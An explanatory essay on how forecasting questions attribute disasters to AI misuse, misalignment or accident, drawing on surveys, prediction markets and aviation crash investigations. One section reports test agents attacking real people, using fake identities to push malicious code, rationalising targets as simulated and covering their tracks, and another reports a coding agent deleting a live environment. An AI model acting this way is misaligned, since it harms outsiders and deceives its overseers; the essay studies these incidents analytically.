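No two columns match. Eterevsky's market and the rogue-AI market differ on negligence, and both differ from the most likely reading of ZD40 on the terrorist's query. A forecaster who expects careless operators to cause most AI disasters should give the two markets very different probabilities, even for the same number of deaths.

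### A hacking test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

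No one intended this. The testers wanted the agents to attack a simulated network, not strangers, and no outsider had taken control of the agents.

It is harder to say whether the agents went beyond their instructions. The testers had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against others. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

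But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The choice of model seems to have mattered too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure treats the runs as independent, but they were not entirely so, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

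AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This is a lapse in oversight, but a less serious one than leaving a system running after a specific warning about a fault.

The answers so far point to misalignment together with a failure of oversight. But the agent may have mistaken the real people for part of the simulation, in which case its attack on them would look more like a mistake. In August the institute could not say to what extent the agent had believed this.

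Better evidence came two months later, when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulated copies for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If the model had sincerely misunderstood, being told this should have made it attack less often, so the result is strong evidence against a mere mistake.

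Anthropic reached a similar view of the worst run, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). This deserves extra weight because a developer has a strong incentive to blame the way others tested its model. In its first statement, which was more neutral, Anthropic described a need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

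Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents for which there is a stronger case for an accident. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The false instructions at least partly excuse the models' attacks on real computers.

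Even with good evidence, the July test would be hard to classify under some criteria. For example, the clause on misaligned behaviour in Manifold's list of 2025 incidents covers only an AI that pursues goals beyond the intended ones. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal its testers had set, to solve the challenge, but it used unauthorised means. One resolver might treat getting malicious code accepted as a new goal, and another as a step towards the original one. AISI's definition of alignment avoids this problem because it covers both whether a model acts as intended and whether it stays within the limits it has been given. A question writer could also avoid it by adding "or uses means that its operators did not authorise" to the clause.

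The AI Incident Database includes the test without labelling it misuse, misalignment or accident. The title of its entry, listed under *Supply chains*, refers only to "unsanctioned actions". The test qualifies even though it caused no harm, because Atherton and McGregor include near harm that something outside the system prevented, and in this case a human maintainer prevented it.

### An outage at Amazon

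The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, had been involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business. Kiro can make changes by itself. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let it make a change in December 2025, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputed the account and blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said only one service in one region was affected.

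Nobody seems to have intended the outage or taken control of Kiro from outside, and there is no public evidence that managers ignored a known fault. The dispute is whether Kiro went beyond its instructions. Amazon blames excessive permissions, which explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did so. If the newspaper's account is right, the outage was an accident in which the AI made a poor choice and people had removed the safeguard that would have stopped it. If the engineer had asked for the deletion, "user error" would be a fair description.

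The outage was far too small to count for any of the questions above, but a larger one would count for some and not others. The autonomous-equipment entries in the 2025 list would exclude it as "user error". It would probably count under Eterevsky's answer about skipped checks, unless an engineer had reviewed the change. PV50 would exclude it only if analyses blamed humans entirely, as Amazon's explanation effectively does.

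In both Amazon's case and the hacking test, people gave an AI more access than was wise, and the AI used that access in a way they had not wanted. AISI admitted its own part and investigated the model, while Amazon attributed the event to the access controls. A resolver who accepts the operator's label could classify two similar events differently because one operator was more forthcoming. Amazon also built the tool, ran the service and employed the engineer, so it had a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation. Other companies have legal reasons to blame users. OpenAI, for example, cited misuse in its defence against a lawsuit over a user's death.

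### One label or several

Exclusive categories make forecasts easier to use. If each disaster has only one label, the probabilities that the next one will be misuse, misalignment or an accident add up to 100%. Multiple-choice questions require such probabilities, and readers need them to decide how to divide a safety budget.

These categories overlap in real events. AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's sample, and the totals for the six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because some incidents involved several. Attackers often break into an AI system to misuse it, and a model can perform badly while its supervisors miss the errors.

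A rule that allows only one label per disaster has to rank the categories, and the ranking can change the totals a lot. Suppose that of ten disasters, four involve only misuse, three only misalignment and three both. The totals are seven for misuse and three for misalignment if misuse takes priority, but four and six if misalignment does. Allowing several labels gives seven and six, which describes the disasters better but adds up to 13 because three disasters are counted twice.

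Eterevsky planned to resolve a year as N/A if it had only borderline events. A trader objected that this would cancel the profits of people who had bet on an ambiguous outcome, and suggested resolving to a percentage instead. Eterevsky was willing to consider 50%, but thought finer percentages would be too subjective. A flat 50% is simple, but it gives the same result for an agent that exceeded a harmful order as for a chatbot that corrected a terrorist's wiring.

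For most questions about deaths and damage, it is better to let an event have several labels. A writer can publish one question about whether AI caused the harm, and separate Yes-or-No questions about whether a person intended it and whether the AI pursued something unauthorised. The last two can both resolve Yes for the same event. If a question needs exclusive categories, its text should rank them for events that fit more than one, and a writer who mainly wants to learn about misalignment should not rank it last.

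### Evidence of what a model was aiming at

Nobody can observe an AI system's aims directly, but a record of its actions can reveal a lot about them. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code in the July test, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A malfunction usually doesn't adapt when people notice it, so this suggests that the agent was pursuing a goal and that the challenge was an obstacle to it.

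A model's written reasoning is useful but can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor and complicate the study of their behaviour in simulations. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Answers to direct questions can also mislead, since Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

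The best evidence comes from replays in which researchers change one thing at a time, such as what the model knows about its target, but even these can be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better in the replays, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. If a model behaves well in a replay because it has noticed the test, the replay doesn't show that it would have behaved well in the original setting.

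A resolver on a public platform cannot do any of this work and has to rely on what developers and investigators publish, and their searches can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Most companies that use AI agents will not search this thoroughly, so the lack of a misalignment report is weak evidence that no misalignment occurred.

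The standard of proof can therefore matter as much as the definition. The 2025 list's author deliberately kept the requirement for unambiguous evidence strict, so that the entry on misaligned behaviour would resolve Yes only if something new happened. A trader replied that such evidence is never unambiguous, and that the result would reveal more about the resolver than about AI. The trader has a point, since even the July test, with replays and two separate investigations, leaves some doubt about how the model understood its situation.

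Item ZD30 in the study by McCaslin and colleagues is far more lenient. It can resolve Yes if an official or company inquiry finds that an AI from a top laboratory "may have acted" deceptively towards its developers or deployers. The July test might not meet that condition, because the agent mainly deceived strangers. But the item can also resolve Yes if a top laboratory publicly reports deceptive behaviour by an advanced system it created, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 probably qualifies.

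A sensible standard between these two could require a published investigation, by the developer or an independent body with access to the logs, to conclude that the AI more likely than not pursued an aim or used means that its operators had not authorised. The criteria should also say how the question resolves if nobody publishes such an investigation. Resolving the misalignment part as Ambiguous would be fairer than assuming that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Hoffmann makes that assumption, which is reasonable for a researcher sorting hundreds of incidents, but in a forecasting question it would let a company keep misalignment out of the results by not releasing its logs.

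## How much the wording changes the forecast

Making a causal clause stricter should never raise a forecast. The best test of whether forecasters follow this rule is to give randomly chosen groups different versions of one question. Very few researchers have done this for AI disasters. Most comparisons use questions that also differ in threshold, deadline and audience, so they are much weaker evidence.

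### An experiment on AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, which repeated questions from 2022, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this outcome, and another estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. In 2023 a third group received the first wording with a limit of 100 years. No respondent saw more than one version.

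| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 people, mean 15.7%, median 5% | 1,321 people, mean 16.2%, median 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 162 people, mean 20.5%, median 10% | 661 people, mean 19.4%, median 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 655 people, mean 14.4%, median 5% |

The wording about control is narrower. If humanity dies out because it can't control an advanced AI system, AI advances have caused the extinction. But if a government deliberately used an obedient AI to kill everyone, only the broad wording would clearly cover it. The narrower version should therefore have drawn lower answers, but it drew higher ones in both years. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time in groups this large. Each researcher answered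 only one version, so the inconsistency is between groups rather than within any one person's answers.

The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer these questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share change their answer. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. The mean was only about a fifth higher for the narrow wording than for the broad one.

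The narrow wording may have reminded people of a particular way for things to go wrong, and a specific story can seem more likely than the general statement that contains it. Some researchers may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated how likely extinction would be in that case, which is a different question. The 100-year limit moved the mean in the expected direction, but the change was so small that it could be due to chance.

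Wording changes unrelated to causation can affect the forecast more. The same researchers also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% in the table, even though this question assumed that such machines would exist. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave estimates of the risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who did not.

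### The same words put to other respondents

No later survey appears to have repeated the comparison of the two wordings, but two studies from 2026 reused the broad one. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the broad question in November. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of researchers had answered between 0% and 70%. In the same prompt, each model had to choose the most likely primary cause from a list of four, and 88% chose loss of control. If the models were consistent, they would therefore give the narrow wording a probability slightly below 10%. Kauk suggests varying the wording in future runs, which would test this easily.

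Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk about the dangers of AI. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of letting people give any number. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

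The median answer to nearly the same wording was 5% among researchers, 10% among language models and about 50% among people who had chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction. The added assumption probably explains part of the 50%, but who was in the audience surely explains more. The one controlled change in causal wording raised the median from 5% to 10%. When two forecasts come from different groups, the choice of respondents would probably hide an effect of that size.

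### What the LEAP panel forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public. The experts' 62% forecast for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 came from the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median forecast was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so wording can't explain the twofold gap between them unless the public understood the words differently.

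The threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than the threshold of $100 billion in damage. Manifold values a death at $10 million, which makes 50 deaths equivalent to $500 million, or 0.5% of $100 billion. One crowded bus driving off a bridge could kill 50 people, so the forecast probably depends mostly on deaths.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, either autonomous or assisted by AI. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Because this list combines accidents with misuse, a question that excluded misuse would leave out the deliberate attacks and perhaps some of the military cases. The 62% covers all these causes together, so it can't be used to estimate how far the forecast would fall.

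LEAP also covered much larger catastrophes, defined as those that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Institute divided each respondent's first number by their second to get the share of the total risk they attributed to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

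In their written explanations, experts with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those with low shares rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

This disagreement is partly about the future, but it may also be partly about what "caused" means. Suppose two experts both expect a 15% chance of catastrophe. They agree that AI would be involved in 14 of those 15 percentage points and would be the main cause in 6. An expert who counts any involvement will attribute 93% of the risk to AI, while one who counts only main causes will attribute 40%. The Institute's report uses both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related" for these catastrophes, and the second phrase is a much better fit for cases where AI is involved but isn't the main cause.

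In October 2024, 368 Metaculus forecasters gave a median probability of 35% that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI failure. To count, the catastrophe had to result principally from deploying AI. The 35% is close to the experts' share under slow progress, but the Metaculus forecasters answered a year and a half earlier and weren't told to assume any particular rate of progress, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

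### A threefold gap that wording doesn't explain

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. In September 2026, the models' median forecast was a 6% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 with AI as "the proximate cause". LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question, without any assumption about progress. A reader might suspect that the legal phrase explains the difference.

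The forecasts for catastrophes from any cause allow a rough check. A causal clause decides which catastrophes count as AI's, but it can't change how many catastrophes there are. If the models had merely applied a looser test of causation, their total would match the experts' total, and they would attribute less of it to other causes. In fact their total was 8.5%, compared with 4.2% for the experts. Subtracting the AI forecasts leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. The models seem to expect more catastrophes, and the wording probably explains little of the gap. (Subtracting medians is only approximate, and the experts answered a slightly different version of both questions.)

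The four models also disagreed with each other. On the same text, their forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### When a summary changes the question

A forecast's meaning can also change when it is reported. The blogger titotal describes a case from an earlier LEAP report in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, describe progress as rapid. A footnote gave a third version, the probability that the panelists would choose "rapid". The Institute corrected the text.

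titotal shows why the versions differ. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

The same arithmetic applies to any question about AI harm that depends on a panel or an official report. Suppose the 23% were her probability that AI causes a disaster, and the other figures described how often an inquiry would blame AI. She should then forecast 36% on the question. Quoting that 36% as her probability of the disaster would overstate her estimate by more than half.

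### Comparing the platforms

Metaculus has a pair of questions about an event before 2032 "precipitated by AI malfunction". The lower threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the higher one is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. An early draft, in the discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, had only "precipitated by AI". A commenter raised MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that people blame for more than 100 deaths. Nobody made forecasts on the draft, so there is no way to measure how adding "malfunction" changed the forecast.

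In November 2025, the forecast was 80% for the lower threshold, from 141 forecasters, and 40% for the higher one, from 41, according to the listing beside the cyberattack question by dschwarz and will_aldred. Both questions use the same causal phrase, so the difference must come from the thresholds or the forecasters. A year earlier, the forecast for the higher threshold was 25%, according to a comment recorded by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024). It therefore rose 15 points while the headline condition stayed the same, which is a good reason not to compare figures from different years.

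The 80% forecast seems to conflict with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major AI-driven event, if one happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of such an event gives only about 16% by then, even though LEAP required fewer deaths and didn't require a malfunction. LEAP's financial threshold is 100 times higher, which could explain much of the gap. A commenter on Manifold's $1 billion market suggested that the CrowdStrike failure, a faulty software update that crashed computers worldwide in July 2024, might have qualified if an AI had written the bug. Common estimates put the damage at several billion dollars, which is above Metaculus's threshold but far below LEAP's.

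The deadline affects the forecast nearly as much. If the yearly chance of a disaster stays constant from late 2025, a 40% chance by the start of 2032 implies about a 70% chance by the start of 2040.

Manifold's markets add other conditions. One series, which includes *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, requires AI to be the main cause and to have done something malicious, reckless or unwise. A disaster doesn't count if the AI was correctly following an authorised person's orders. *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* also excludes disasters that the operators could have predicted. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires all the deaths to occur within three months.

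| Platform and subject | Threshold | Deadline | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | 141 | November 2025 |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | 41 | November 2025 |
| Manifold, AI as the primary cause (Carlini) | 100 deaths or $100 million in three days | By 2027 | 35% | 3 | December 2025 |
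| Manifold, AI disaster | 10 million deaths | Before 2040 | 18% | 9 | April 2025 |
| Manifold, rogue AI | 1 million deaths | Before 2040 | 10% | 3 | April 2025 |
| Manifold, deaths caused by AI | 5% of humans in three months | Before 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |

The rogue-AI market had a lower price than the market requiring ten times as many deaths. The two prices can be consistent, because a disaster that operators had been warned about could count in the second market but not in the first. But three traders are too few to show that anyone had thought about the difference. A single bet can move the price of a thinly traded Manifold market far, and other traders have little reason to correct it if they must wait until 2040 to be paid.

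An earlier version of the disaster series, with a 2029 deadline, did contain a contradiction. In early 2025 its markets gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000, although any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. If thin trading can put the probabilities for two thresholds in the wrong order under the same wording, it can also create or hide a gap of a few percentage points between two wordings.

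Carlini's market has a similar problem. Its three highest ranges, which run from 1,000 deaths to over 100,000, all stood at 5%, probably because nobody had bothered to trade them. It is unlikely that anyone thought 100,000 deaths within three days exactly as likely as 5,000.

### Forecasting the resolver

*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, by the series' author, explains that the markets are meant to show how quickly the probability falls as disasters get larger. Using the same wording at every threshold is a good way to do this. But the author had not decided how to treat several grey areas, including whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. The answer would depend partly on how easily people could point to a blunder by the laboratory's staff.

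A commenter on the market about 5% of humanity had the same doubt. The commenter thought such a disaster would most likely involve somebody using AI to start a pandemic, and asked whether that would count.

Traders in these markets have to forecast the author's decision as well as the disaster. Let *m* be the chance of a disaster that clearly counts, *u* the chance of a borderline one, and *q* the chance that the resolver would accept a borderline one. If at most one of the two disasters happens, the forecast should be

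*m* + *qu*.

With *m* at 2%, *u* at 6% and *q* at one half, the forecast is 5%. It should fall to 2% if the author then announces that AI-built pandemics don't count, and rise to 8% if the author announces that they do, though the trader's beliefs about AI and pandemics wouldn't have changed. Someone who sees only the 5% can't separate the trader's estimate of the chance of a disaster from the trader's guess about whether the author would count it.

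## Pilot or automation in air crashes

Past air crashes can help traders guess how a resolver will treat a borderline disaster. Airliners have relied on automation for decades, their flight recorders usually survive, and professional investigators publish detailed reports. Even so, official bodies have often disagreed about whether the crew or the aircraft caused a crash, and some have reversed an earlier decision years later.

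### What a resolver can take from a crash report

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for crash investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains the annex. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. Countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can take part and comment on the draft report. If the lead country rejects their comments, they can ask it to append them to the final report.

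Annex 13 defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This is weaker than the but-for test. Suppose a broken alert raises the chance of a crash from 45% to 50%, and the plane crashes. The broken alert is a contributing factor. But if a working alert would never cause a crash, the probability of causation is (50 − 45)/50, or 10%, so the plane would probably have crashed anyway.

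Countries also present causes differently. American law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine a "probable cause", which it usually states in a few sentences before adding contributing factors. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the approach, including a pilot's unintended deactivation of the automatic speed control. It listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. A question would therefore resolve Yes if it asked whether automation "contributed", but No if it required automation to be "the primary cause".

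Indonesian investigators list contributing factors in chronological order and state that the order doesn't show how much each one contributed, so a resolver can't treat the first factor listed as the primary cause.

The most useful parts of a crash report are the recorded facts, such as what the software did and how the crew responded. A resolver can also check whether the investigators named a system as a cause or contributing factor. But investigators working under Annex 13 don't say who was at fault, and Carlini's question depends on that. A probable cause is also not a legal finding, and American law bars the Board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

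### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the aircraft's nose is already high relative to the oncoming air, the engines tend to push it higher. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

MCAS worked only with the wing flaps up and the autopilot off. If a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too high an angle, the software moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second for up to about nine seconds, or roughly 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with switches on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again if the reading was still too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

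On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the tail and flew on to Jakarta.

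On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after it left Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the tail motor, as Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had advised after the first crash. But the engines were still at high power, and the plane was soon flying too fast for the crew to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the plane dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

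Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on 25 October 2019, with nine contributing factors:

1. Boeing made assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions that turned out to be wrong, although they followed industry guidelines.
2. Because of these assumptions and an incomplete review of the alerts crews would face, reliance on one sensor seemed acceptable.
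3. That reliance made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
4. Manuals and training gave crews no guidance on MCAS.
5. An alert that should have shown a disagreement between the two sensors did not work.
6. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and not noticed.
7. The investigators could not establish that engineers had tested the sensor properly after installing it.
8. The crew of the previous flight left important details out of the aircraft's log.
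9. The crew of the final flight did not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls effectively, and some of their weaknesses had already appeared in training.

Five of the nine factors concern the aircraft's design and documentation, and only the last concerns the crew of the final flight. This count doesn't measure Boeing's share of the cause, because the first three factors describe stages of one design decision and the investigators could easily have combined them. Nurcahyo Utomo, who presented the findings, told reporters that the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. He came close to calling each one a but-for cause, though "might" leaves room for doubt.

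In March 2020, Ethiopia's investigators published an interim report that focused on MCAS and Boeing's training for it. In their final report, of 23 December 2022, they concluded that the most probable cause was MCAS repeatedly commanding the nose down after receiving false sensor data.

The NTSB published its objections four days later. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but thought the crew could have recovered by properly following the procedures they had. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, similarly objected in January 2023 that the report should say more about the crew's actions before MCAS first activated, including their failure to follow the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Both agencies also believed that a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault in the aircraft.

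Ethiopia and the US both had interests to protect, because Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the FAA had certified the aircraft. France had less at stake, so its objection about the crew is harder to dismiss. All three countries accepted that MCAS was a cause, but they disagreed about what else belonged in the report.

There is also good evidence that the crews' mistakes were a predictable result of the design. Three crews had MCAS activate on a false reading, and two of them crashed. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, even if 99 of 100 crews responded correctly. A US House committee made this estimate public in December 2019.

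### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered storm clouds over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the nose is too high and the wings lose much of their lift.

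One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The stall warning probably made the crew's task harder. Its software ignored speed readings below 60 knots, so it fell silent when the plane was flying slowest. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

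The BEA's final report of July 2012 describes a chain of events in which the probes became blocked, the autopilot disconnected, the pilot made inappropriate inputs, and the crew failed to recognise the stall and recover. The investigators also examined reasons a crew might react this way, including gaps in training and confusing cockpit indications.

The French courts considered a different question, whether Airbus and Air France had committed manslaughter. Their answer changed several times.

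- **2019:** The investigating judges dismissed the case against both companies.
- **May 2021:** The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal and sent both companies to trial, as AIN's *Airbus To Appeal New Charges Stemming from 2009 A330 Crash* (2021) reported.
- **April 2023:** A lower court acquitted them. It found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, in the words quoted by Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).
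- **21 May 2026:** After an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies and gave each the maximum fine of €225,000.

The acquittal shows that a case can fail on the causal link alone. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash. In 2023 they failed to prove causation.

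According to its summary of the judgment, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) found on appeal that Airbus's fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. It also found fault with Air France's training. Airbus had argued that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the accident and broke the causal chain. Lawyers call a later human choice that breaks the chain an intervening act. The court rejected the argument, so the crew's mistakes did not excuse Airbus.

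The court also held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). This makes more sense as a statement about legal responsibility than about causes, because the plane would not have stalled if the pilot had kept the nose down. A resolver who treated it as a finding that the companies were the sole cause would be misreading it.

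Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and a lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal. Searchers had recovered the flight recorders in 2011, so the reversal seems to reflect a new judgment about causation more than new evidence about the flight.

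### The two cases under the causal tests

The table compares MCAS with the disconnection of Air France 447's autopilot. It ignores, for now, whether either system is AI.

| Test | MCAS in the two 737 MAX crashes | Autopilot disconnection on Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Yes, compared with software that checks both sensors | Depends on what replaces the disconnection |
| A substantial factor | Yes | Open |
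| A primary cause | Yes | Probably not |
| The primary cause | Yes for flight 302 on Ethiopia's finding, open for Lion Air | No |

Boeing's redesigned version of MCAS is a good counterfactual baseline for the original. The new software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree too much. With that version, a single false reading would not have caused MCAS to push the nose down in either crash. The safe flight on the evening before the Lion Air crash suggests that the crews' responses may also have been but-for causes, but MCAS would still be one.

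Choosing a baseline for Air France 447 is harder. If the probes had kept working, the autopilot would have stayed on and the plane would almost certainly have reached Paris. But that comparison removes the ice, so the blocked probes become the but-for cause and the disconnection only their result. If the autopilot had stayed on with false speed readings, it might have flown the plane into a different danger. If the crew had already been flying by hand, they would still have lost their speed readings, though perhaps they would have been less surprised.

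The substantial-factor test separates the two systems more clearly because it gives weight to whether a force was still acting when the harm occurred. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the end or close to it, whereas the Air France autopilot had disconnected and left the crew with an aircraft they could have kept flying level. A resolver who counts the misleading stall warning could still call the automation as a whole a substantial factor in that crash, so the criteria should specify which part of the automation to consider.

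The 2026 conviction over Air France 447 makes it easier to argue that Airbus was a primary cause of the deaths, but it isn't necessarily a finding against the company's automation. Insurance Journal reports that the prosecutors' case concerned poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier sensor problems, so someone could accept the whole judgment and still conclude that the autopilot worked properly.

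The same problem arises with MCAS, but the link between the company and the software is much closer. In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in an American civil case. The unsafe feature was the software, so a resolver using Carlini's test could reasonably treat Boeing's liability as fault on the part of MCAS. The Lion Air crew also had not meaningfully reviewed MCAS's decisions, because nobody had told them the system existed.

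### Would either system count as AI?

Neither system would likely count as AI under most current criteria. MCAS, which was not trained on data, compared a reading with a threshold and moved the tail at a set speed. The A330's autopilot and stall warning also followed rules that engineers had written.

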